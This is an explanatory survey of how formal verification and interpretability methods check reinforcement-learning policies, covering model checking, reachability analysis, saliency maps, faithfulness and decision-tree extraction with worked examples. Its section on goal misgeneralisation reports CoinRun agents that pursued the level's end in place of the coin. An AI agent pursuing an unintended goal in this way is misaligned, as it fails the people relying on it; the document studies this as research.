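# Interpretability and explainability as complements to the formal verification of reinforcement-learning policies

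## What does it mean to verify a policy, and what does it mean to explain one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, which leads to a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to maximise the total reward. The policy is usually a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights. Training sets these weights, and nobody can tell what the policy will do by reading them.

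This problem matters little in a video game, but it matters more in choosing drug doses for patients with sepsis or setting the rate at which a server sends data over the internet, both of which researchers have trained policies to do. Two bodies of work address it. Formal verification treats the policy as a mathematical object and tries to prove that it has a stated property. Interpretability and explainability research tries to show a person what the policy responds to and how it computes its choices.

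### Policies, Markov decision processes and induced Markov chains

A proof about a policy needs a model of the world in which the policy acts. The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and a transition function Tr, where Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each state is a list of features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and most recent dose. The next state depends only on the present state and action. For verification, the MDP also has labels, such as "survival", that mark the states in which some statement is true.

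A deterministic policy picks one action for each observation, and a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A safety rule can affect this sum only through the rewards. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) argue that rewards generally cannot express complex safety requirements, so they write the requirement separately, as a specification.

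A four-state model from *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) shows how this works. COOL-MC is a program that verifies and explains trained policies. The model is a simplified version of a sepsis model with 717 states and 25 actions. The patient starts in state 0, where the policy chooses between two actions. Action a0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to survival with probability 0.3. Action a1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. State 1 has a single action, after which the patient survives with probability 0.8 and dies with probability 0.2.

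Once a policy fixes every choice, the MDP becomes an induced Markov chain, in which transitions depend only on chance. If the policy picks a0, the patient can survive immediately or by way of state 1, so the probability of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If it picks a1, the patient can survive only by way of state 1, and the probability is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

A stochastic policy induces a chain too. Its transition probabilities are averages over the actions, weighted by the policy's action probabilities: Tr(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Tr(s, a, s′), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes a in s. A policy that picks a0 nine times in ten therefore gives a survival probability of 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.806. Considering only the most probable action would give 0.86 again. Gross and Spieker tried both versions on a policy for the game Crazy Climber. The probability of an eventual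 collision was 0 with only the most probable actions and 1 with the policy's real action probabilities, presumably because a rare bad action will eventually occur in a run without a time limit. A verification result therefore holds only for the exact policy that was modeled, and a similar policy can behave quite differently.

Specifications for such chains are often written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The query for the example, P=?(◇ survival), returns the probability that the patient eventually (◇) reaches a state labeled "survival". A requirement replaces the question mark with a threshold. P≥0.8(◇ survival) is true of the policy that picks a0 and false of the one that picks a1. PCTL also has an "until" operator, which can express properties such as the probability of surviving without passing through state 1 (0.3 under a0, zero under a1).

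A model checker is a program that computes these answers for models too large to work out by hand. COOL-MC, which uses a model checker called Storm, builds the chain starting from the initial state. It queries the policy for an action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this from each new state. The model therefore excludes states the policy can never reach. Because the procedure only queries the policy, the number of layers in the network does not matter. However, the states and actions must be discrete, and the policy must choose each action from its current observation alone.

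### One decision or a whole run

Many policies act on continuous quantities such as distances and speeds, so no program can list their states one by one. Neural-network verifiers instead check whole regions of inputs at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the field by how much of a policy's behaviour a proof covers. Step-wise verification checks whether any input in a given region can produce a forbidden action, while multi-step verification checks whether any run of the policy in its environment can reach an unsafe state.

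A robot might use a network that scores three actions (forward, left and right) and carry out the action with the highest score. The input region contains every sensor reading that is possible, allowing for noise, when an obstacle is directly ahead. The unsafe set contains every output in which "forward" has the highest score or ties for it. A verifier can search the region for an input whose output is in the unsafe set. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes this kind of query, in which the verifier either finds such an input, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

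The other way is to compute the set of all outputs that the policy can produce from the region. Computing the exact set often takes too much computation, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe outputs, the policy cannot produce one from that region and is proved safe there.

Suppose the score for "forward" minus the higher of the other two scores actually ranges from −3 to −1, so the robot never drives forward. Bounds of −4 and −0.5 prove this, but looser bounds of −4 and 0.5 overlap the unsafe set and are inconclusive, even though the policy is just as safe. The verifier can then split the input region into smaller pieces, which have tighter bounds, and try again. If the whole over-approximated set lies inside the unsafe set, every input in the region violates the property, although one such input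 is enough to prove a violation.

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, define the two main criteria for judging verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Every method in their survey is sound, but some give up completeness for speed. That is a reasonable trade where safety is at stake, because a sound but incomplete verifier can raise false alarms or return "unknown", but it cannot falsely report that the model it was given satisfies a property.

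Step-wise proofs are the more mature kind and need no model of the environment, but they don't cover what happens after each step. For example, a car may obey the rule "never accelerate when an obstacle is within ten metres" at every step and still be going too fast to stop in time when it gets that close.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, analyze runs by following a set of states through time. They start with all possible starting states, compute every state that the policy and the environment could produce one step later, and repeat the process from the resulting set. The policy is safe over the chosen number of steps if none of these sets overlaps the set of states to avoid at that time. As before, the computed sets can be larger than the true ones without invalidating a proof of safety, but in practice the excess accumulates from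 step to step.

Suppose a vehicle starts somewhere between positions 1 and 2, and the policy moves it halfway towards zero at each step. Its true position lies between 0.5 and 1 after one step and between 0.25 and 0.5 after two. Now suppose a crude verifier computes only that the first move is between −1 and −0.5, without tracking which move goes with which position. It has to allow for a vehicle at 1 that moves by −1 and one at 2 that moves by −0.5, so its range of positions is 0 to 1.5 after one step and −0.75 to 1.5 after two. If there is a ditch at −0.5, the verifier cannot rule out a fall into it, even though the vehicle can never reach it. Everett and colleagues reduce this overestimate by tracking the relation between the state and the action. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to analyse all the steps in one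 pass, as a single large computation that contains a copy of the closed loop for each step.

Following sets of states for a fixed number of steps doesn't show what happens after the last step. Amir and colleagues met the same limit because their search for bad runs of up to k steps could find a violation but could not rule out a later one. They added k-induction, in which the verifier looks for any sequence of k steps that ends in a bad state, starting from any state, including those the system might never visit. If no such sequence exists, no run of k steps or more can end in a bad state, and the bounded search covers shorter runs. If one exists but starts in a state the system may never reach, the result is inconclusive and the verifier has to increase k.

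The worst-case question "Can any run reach an unsafe state?" is not always useful. In the sepsis example, the answer is yes for both policies because a patient can die under either. We can distinguish the policies only by the probabilities, 0.86 and 0.32.

The form of a counterexample depends on the property being verified. For a property of a single decision, it is an input. For a worst-case property of runs, it is one bad run. For a limit on a probability, it may have to be a set of runs. Suppose the specification allows the patient to die with probability at most 0.65. Under the policy that picks a1, the patient dies at once with probability 0.6, or by way of state 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Neither probability exceeds the limit alone, but they add up to 0.68, so the counterexample needs both runs.

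All of these methods assess a finished policy without changing it, whereas a shield is a component that blocks actions it classifies as too risky while the policy runs.

### Readable policies and explanations of opaque ones

A person can understand some policies by reading them. "If the obstacle is closer than two metres and the speed is above ten, brake; otherwise carry on" is a complete policy for a very simple car. Such a policy is interpretable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls a policy inherently understandable when its own form, such as a set of rules, a decision tree, an equation or a program, shows why it makes each decision. Size also matters, since a tree with fifty thousand branches is no easier to read than a neural network.

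An explanation, by contrast, is an account that a separate method produces of a policy that stays opaque. Researchers can train a surrogate, a simpler policy that is often a decision tree, to imitate a neural policy. They can then put the surrogate in charge as an interpretable policy, or leave the network in charge and use the surrogate only to explain it. In the second case, the reader understands the approximation and not the original policy, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) stress in an earlier survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The surrogate has also learned only from situations that came up while the original was running, so it may go wrong in new ones. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, lists 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that train a surrogate.

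A local explanation accounts for one decision in one state, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. Saulières adds a level in between, the explanation of a particular sequence of events, and notes that the field has no agreed taxonomy. The braking rule above supports several kinds of local explanation. Suppose the car is travelling at speed twenty on a wet road and brakes with an obstacle one metre away.

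- An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values are enough to fix the decision, whatever the others are. Here it is the distance and the speed, and the road surface drops out.
- A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change can alter the decision. Distance is one such set, and speed is another.
- Feature importance gives each feature a score for how much the policy's choices depend on it. One method, which Gross uses, shuffles the values of one feature across many observations and measures how the policy's choice of action changes.

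Anyone can find these sets in a three-part rule by inspection. The same definitions apply to a network with dozens of inputs, but finding the sets becomes a computational problem.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from interpretability by design, which builds models that are readable from the start, and from work that explains single decisions. Mechanistic work aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. In one case, they found that a small network had learned to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) using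 Fourier transforms, a signal-processing technique that few people would think of using for sums.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can be clear and convincing but wrong about the policy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its decision. Researchers often confuse the two. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language systems, but the distinction applies unchanged to policies. Milani and colleagues give much the same warning about agents that produce natural-language reasons for their actions after the fact.

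Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful, because they would already have to know how the model works. Showing that explanations help users is also only weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight words, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A more direct test is to erase the inputs that the explanation marks as important and see whether the model's decision changes.

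The usual measure for surrogates is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate makes the same decision as the original. Even full agreement would not show that the two reach their decisions in the same way. A program that adds by carrying digits gives the same sums as the network that uses Fourier transforms. This difference would not matter for a proof about behaviour, because two policies that agree on every input have the same behavioural properties. But surrogates seldom agree with the original on every input, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable for explanations in general. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

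How much fidelity a surrogate needs depends on where it disagrees with the original policy. In the sepsis example, only state 0 offers a choice of action, so any surrogate will match the policy in the other three states. The policy picks a0 in state 0. A surrogate that picks a1 there has a fidelity of 75 per cent, counted over states, but a survival probability of 0.32, compared with 0.86 for the original.

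## What does each method leave unanswered on its own?

The argument for combining verification with explanation rests on four claims:

- A proof covers only the property, the environment model and the inputs that somebody chose.
- A proof establishes that a policy has a property but gives no reason why.
- Verifiers cannot yet handle many of the policies and properties that matter in practice.
- Explanations can help where proofs stop, although they usually carry no guarantee of their own.

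The evidence for the limits of proofs is strong. The evidence that explanations make up for them is weaker.

### Proofs of the wrong property

A policy can satisfy a property for an uninteresting reason. For example, a robot that never moves will never drive forward into an obstacle. A model checker that looks for violations only in states labeled "obstacle ahead" will pass any policy if the modeler forgot to include obstacles. Both proofs would be sound. An engineer can add a requirement, such as that the robot eventually reaches its destination, but only if they think of it.

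Often nobody writes the requirements down at all. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, note that operators and product managers often take safety constraints for granted without specifying them. Violations are also rare in the records of a working system, so engineers cannot easily recover the missing rules from data. The difference between what people want from a policy and what they have written down is the specification gap. (People can also misread a specification that does exist, which is a separate problem.)

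Even a heavily studied system may have only a short list of properties to verify. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the ten properties that researchers use to test verifiers on it. Four are checked on all 45 networks, and the other six are each checked on a single network. Proving all ten would not show whether the networks satisfy any other property.

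### Proofs about the wrong world

A correct specification can still give a misleading result if the environment model is wrong. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from an annual comparison of tools that verify a neural controller together with the system it controls. In one task, a collision avoidance system advises a pilot every second to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow most of its advice with any of several accelerations. Some tools cannot efficiently track every choice, so they may assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the two aircraft closer together.

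For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the tool CORA proved the system safe when the pilot was assumed to choose the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot was assumed to choose the worst one. The two tests used the same networks and specification and differed only in the model of the pilot.

This model gap is hard to close. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that real systems rarely have good simulators and that some, such as a data centre's cooling plant, are too complex to model properly. Real systems also change in ways the policy cannot observe, as when a motor wears out. Marzari and colleagues write that most verification methods nevertheless assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and they regard it as an open question whether a guarantee should cover one environment or a set of possible ones.

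Researchers sometimes also simplify the network to make it easier to verify, in which case the proof covers only the simplified version. Kaulen and colleagues describe vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with far fewer layers than usual and one kind of internal operation swapped for another. For a database-indexing benchmark, the researchers replaced a tree of networks with a single larger network.

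Verification results also depend on the set of starting states. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, but only after its developers shrank the range of each of the four starting values to 40 per cent of the task's range. That leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, of the original starting states.

Marzari and colleagues warn that step-wise proofs, which use no environment model, can also miss small errors that add up over a long run. Suppose a car starts two metres from the edge of the road, and a verifier proves that the effect of sensor noise on any one steering decision can shift the car by at most one centimetre. If the errors all point the same way, the car can reach the edge after 200 steps, even though every decision stayed within the proved limit.

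### Goal misgeneralisation

A policy can also do what its designers want throughout training by coincidence. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward, so the reward matched the intended goal. The agents became good at these levels, but when the coin was placed randomly, they missed it and ran to the end of the level.

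This is goal misgeneralisation: the policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. In both studies, more varied training reduced the problem. In the replication, placing the coins at random within the last 20 per cent of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, an algorithm called ACE that continues training on levels with moved coins but without reward information. The resulting agent reportedly pursued the coin. All of these remedies need levels in which the coin is not at the end.

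Verification, too, can expose this fault only if somebody has thought of moving the coin. Suppose a model checker had a model of the original training levels and the specification P≥0.9(◇ coin). An agent that always runs to the wall would pass if it survived the obstacles often enough. The same agent would probably fail if the model included levels with moved coins.

CoinRun also shows that the reason a property holds matters when the policy runs in conditions that the proof did not cover. As long as the coin stays by the wall, an agent that reaches it for the wrong reason does as well as one that reaches it for the right reason.

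### What verifiers can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest for neural-network verifiers, which included 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The smallest networks have about 100 parameters and encode logic problems that test the verifiers themselves. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A network from a problem about the stability of a drone controller has 275 parameters, and one that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images has about 203,000.

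These numbers describe what the tools attempt, and a tool may still run out of time. They are also a poor guide to difficulty. For the largest network, some problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters, but their internal operations are harder to bound than those of simpler networks.

The contest concerns the inputs and outputs of networks in isolation. Proofs about whole runs deal with much smaller controllers. The ARCH-COMP comparison had four tools and twelve tasks, and these are some of CORA's results:

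| Task | Hidden layers of the controller | Length of run | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor altitude | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved | 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved | 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | unknown | 95 s |

The docking policy has to keep the spacecraft below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Its simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's over-approximation grew so much over time that CORA could not prove anything. The two navigation controllers are the same size and do the same job, yet one took about 180 times as long to verify as the other. The easier one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single states.

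Marzari and colleagues complain that multi-step verification of reinforcement-learning policies has no standard benchmarks. ARCH-COMP partly fills that gap, but Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning when describing only two of its twelve tasks, docking and navigation. In most of the others, the controller learned by imitating an existing controller, or the description doesn't say how it was trained.

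Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because a verifier has to account for every internal state that some past sequence of observations could have produced, and it cannot easily exclude the impossible ones. Marzari and colleagues also list policies built on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, as an open problem. These policies can respond to histories of varying length, and their attention operations do not fit the methods that work for simpler networks.

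### Why exact verification is hard

Most of the networks in these tests use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When each neuron is fixed as on (positive) or off, the network reduces to a linear function, and a simple property is easy to check. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network.

A ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, which is a stronger reason to doubt that a shortcut exists than the large number of patterns, since that number alone doesn't rule one out. A 3-SAT problem gives a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

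Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark, contributed by Edoardo Manino, that turns 3-SAT problems into networks with one hidden layer. One way to build such a network is as follows:

1. Represent each variable by an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. Give each clause one neuron. For the clause above, it computes max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃). This equals 1 for the only true-false choice that breaks the clause (x₂ true, the others false) and 0 for the other seven.
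3. Make the first output 1 minus the sum of these neurons. If every input is 0 or 1, this output reaches 1 only when all the clauses are true.
4. Give each variable two more neurons, which together compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1). This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Make the second output the sum of these values.

The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, along with a large family of other hard problems, which is what it means for exact verification to be NP-hard.

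The result is about the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. A verifier can often show that most neurons stay on, or stay off, throughout the input region, so it only has to split cases for the rest. Another benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that fewer neurons are stable in this way. The new network computes the same function but is harder to verify, so the difficulty depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. In practice, users set a time limit and accept that the answer may be "unknown".

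A "proved" result also depends on the verifier working correctly, so the competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples, where a claimed proof probably indicates a bug. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, searches samples for violations and can report that a property holds when it finds none. Its developer describes those results as high-confidence but unsound.

Rounding is also a problem because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a tolerance can no longer turn a true property into a false one, but cases very close to the boundary can still depend on details of the software.

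Some methods try to find *every* input that leads to an unsafe action, which would show engineers where a policy fails. This is even harder than finding one such input. Marzari and colleagues report that, in a test on an aircraft collision avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. A map of the unsafe region helps with debugging, but it doesn't show what the policy is responding to.

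### What saliency maps show

Explanations are supposed to supply that information. For policies that act on images, a common kind is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the image that affect the policy's output most. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested three ways of making one:

- A Jacobian map measures how sensitive the scores for the possible actions are to a tiny change in each pixel.
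- A perturbation map blurs one small region at a time and measures how much the output changes.
- An object map does the same after covering a whole object, such as an enemy, with the background colour.

Some saliency maps show how much an action's score changes when part of an image is blurred. Many feature-importance methods apply the same idea to named inputs such as speed. Suppose a driving policy gives braking a score of 3, which drops to 1 when someone blurs a pedestrian in the image and to 2.9 when they blur a tree. The saliency map will be bright on the pedestrian, but it shows only that changing those pixels changed that score in that image, not that the policy has learned to brake for pedestrians.

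Atrey and colleagues found that researchers often made this kind of leap. Of the 90 papers they searched, 11 used saliency maps to make claims about game-playing agents, 46 claims in all. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

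They then tested three hypotheses on agents they had trained to play two Atari games. They used versions of the games that let them change the state directly, for example by moving an object, after which the game drew the new image.

The first hypothesis came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top layers. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it became fainter when they moved the bricks left and brighter when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

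The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, including freezing it and replacing it with random numbers. The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so the score did affect its behaviour. But the saliency maps hardly changed, and they gave almost no indication of how badly each change would affect the agent. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, and it was statistically significant for only one of the four changes.

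It seemed clear to people watching the game that enemies became more salient as they came closer to the player. But in 1,000 frames of play, the correlations between distance and saliency were weak. They were statistically significant for two of the five enemies, but in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the enemies, they found no significant effect on saliency for any of the five.

The study covers only two games and one type of agent, and later explanation methods may do better. The inference from "these pixels affect the output" to "the agent has learned this concept" failed, but the study does not show that the maps were wrong about the pixels. Even the failure of that inference is less certain in the Breakout case, because an agent might aim at tunnels on only one side of the screen. Still, people who claimed that an agent had learned a concept had rarely done the experiments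 that could distinguish these possibilities.

Some newer work tries to avoid the leap by querying the policy directly. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from one decision, changes one feature by one step, such as moving a taxi to the next square, and checks which action the policy takes in the new state. It continues outwards for as long as the action stays the same. This gives a connected region of states with the same action, along with the smallest changes that alter the action. For policies with discrete states and fixed choices, the result is exact, given the features the user has chosen.

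One experiment used a game in which a taxi collects and delivers passengers. A nearly optimal policy's decision to pick up a passenger held in only three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. That makes sense, since the destination doesn't affect whether the taxi can pick the passenger up. A decision to drive south held in 125 states. A half-trained policy in the same square chose to drive north, away from the passenger, and any single change to the state altered its decision.

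### States that never occur

Another problem with methods that change one input at a time is that inputs are often related. For example, a car might observe its distance from an obstacle, its speed, and the time to collision, which is distance divided by speed. One policy calculates the time from the distance and speed and brakes if it is below three seconds. Another applies the same threshold directly to the time-to-collision input and ignores the other two. The two policies behave identically in every possible situation.

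Suppose the obstacle is 20 metres away and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is two seconds and both policies brake. If only the speed is changed, to 1 metre per second, the first policy calculates 20 seconds and stops braking, while the second still reads two seconds and keeps braking. Speed seems important to one policy and irrelevant to the other, but only because of an observation that no working sensor could produce. A neural network has never trained on such combinations, so its response to them may be an accident of training.

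The test correctly shows which inputs each policy uses, but it doesn't show what either policy would do if the car were actually slower, because the time to collision would then change too.

Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring or masking part of a frame can produce an image that the game would never draw. Changing the game state instead avoids this, but it requires a simulator that allows such changes, and changing one thing can affect others. Moving the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that the regions found by their exact search may also include states that the agent could never reach from the one under study.

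In verification, the worst that impossible inputs can cause is a false alarm, but in an explanation they can overstate or understate a feature's importance in real use.

A verifier can be restricted to realistic images by attaching a network that generates them, as was done in the taxiing benchmark. The verifier then searches over the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings, instead of over every combination of pixels. But the proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, so a model gap remains between those images and real ones.

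### Explanations as hypotheses

Unproved explanations can still be useful. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring, and they recommend turning each map into a claim that an experiment could refute, of the form "these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour". If the claim is wrong, the experiment will show it, and the researcher has lost only some time.

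In a simple grid world, for example, Elashkin and Grumberg's method found a state where a trained agent moved forward but would have chosen differently after almost any small change. They also found cases in which an agent would turn into a wall if it were facing another way. These weaknesses had not shown in the agent's total reward. An engineer could check whether the agent ever reaches such states and, if so, write a property that rules out the bad action.

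This defence works only for explanations that raise suspicion. If an explanation looks reassuring, nobody has a reason to run the next experiment, and its errors are likely to go unnoticed. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin always stands next to the wall, so a saliency map with a bright patch in that corner would fit both an agent that is pursuing the coin and one that is heading for the wall. Someone would still have to think of moving the coin to tell the two apart.

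## Can a policy be rewritten so that people can read it and a prover can check it?

Engineers can replace a neural policy with a readable surrogate, usually a decision tree or a short program, and verify the surrogate. Making the surrogate is called policy extraction or distillation. People can then read the same policy that the prover checks, so they don't need a separate explanation, which could be unfaithful to the policy.

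For small control tasks, researchers have converted neural-network policies into policies that people can read and a prover can check. But the proof covers only the extracted policy, not the network it imitates, and extracted policies that perform well are often too large to read.

### How VIPER extracts a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which later work in this area often builds on. It needs a trained network, the teacher, and the teacher's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterwards. VIPER then works as follows:

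1. Let the teacher act in the environment, and record each state it visits and the action it chooses there.
2. Train a decision tree on these records with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly looks for the feature and threshold that best separate the actions.
3. Let the tree act. Record the states that the tree visits, but pair each one with the action the teacher would have chosen.
4. Add these records to the old ones, train a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

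VIPER takes the third step from DAgger, an earlier imitation algorithm. This step lets the tree learn what to do after its own mistakes, which the teacher's runs would not include.

VIPER's own addition is to give more weight to states where a mistake loses more reward. The weight of a state is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the expected reward from following the teacher minus the expected reward from taking the worst action first. In the sepsis example, if survival earns a reward of 1 and death 0, state 0 has a weight of 0.86 − 0.32 = 0.54. The other states offer no choice of action, so their weight is zero and VIPER would draw all its training examples from state 0. The surrogate with a fidelity of 75 per cent but a survival probability of only 0.32 would get all of these examples wrong.

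The weighting also makes trees smaller, because the tree does not add branches for decisions that hardly matter. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger's needed 7,967. Both trees took a list of numbers as input, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, instead of the screen image.

### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) used VIPER to train a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart. The version in their slides has only two tests and three leaves. Here θ is the angle of the pole in radians (positive when it leans right) and ω is the rate at which the angle changes.

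| Leaf | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A | θ ≤ −0.014 | push the cart left |
| B | θ > −0.014 and ω ≤ −0.201 | push the cart left |
| C | θ > −0.014 and ω > −0.201 | push the cart right |

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the policy never pushes left when the pole leans right by 0.05 or more. Leaf A cannot break this rule, because it applies only when the angle is at most −0.014. Leaf C cannot either, because it pushes right. But leaf B pushes left when, for example, θ is 0.05 and ω is −0.3, so the policy violates the rule.

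The leaf also shows why the rule fails. The pole leans right but is already swinging back quickly, and a push to the left slows the swing, so the policy is sensible and the rule was badly written. If the engineer limits the rule to cases where ω is at least −0.1, leaf B no longer applies and the prover can prove the rule.

A constraint solver does the same thing for larger trees. It takes each leaf's conditions as inequalities, together with a statement that the property is false, and searches for a counterexample that satisfies them all.

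A proof about a whole run must also account for how the pole moves. In a simplified model, each push changes ω by 0.3 in the opposite direction, and θ changes by 0.02 × ω at each step. The pole starts with θ between −0.02 and 0.02 and ω between −0.1 and 0.1, and the angle must stay within 0.06 of upright.

- Leaf A applies to the starting states with θ ≤ −0.014. After the push, θ is between −0.022 and −0.012 and ω is between 0.2 and 0.4.
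- Leaf B applies to none of them.
- Leaf C applies to the rest. After the push, θ is between −0.016 and 0.022 and ω is between −0.4 and −0.2.

One box of states has become two, and both are safe. At the next step, the box from leaf A overlaps two leaves and the box from leaf C overlaps all three, so there are five boxes. None of them contains an angle more than 0.024 from upright, which proves the property for two steps. But the number of boxes can triple at every step, so there could be up to 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, after 200 steps, although in practice many boxes are empty or lie inside others.

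### What the proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues verified a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, in which a single paddle has to keep a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in tests. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, which would mean the tree never loses.

The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. By studying this case, Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and they added one node at the top of the tree to correct it. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem, without changing the tree. In both cases, a second check proved that the policy never loses. Each check took just under five seconds.

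This is the best case for policy extraction, because the prover found a fault that testing had missed and the structure of the tree let people repair the fault by hand.

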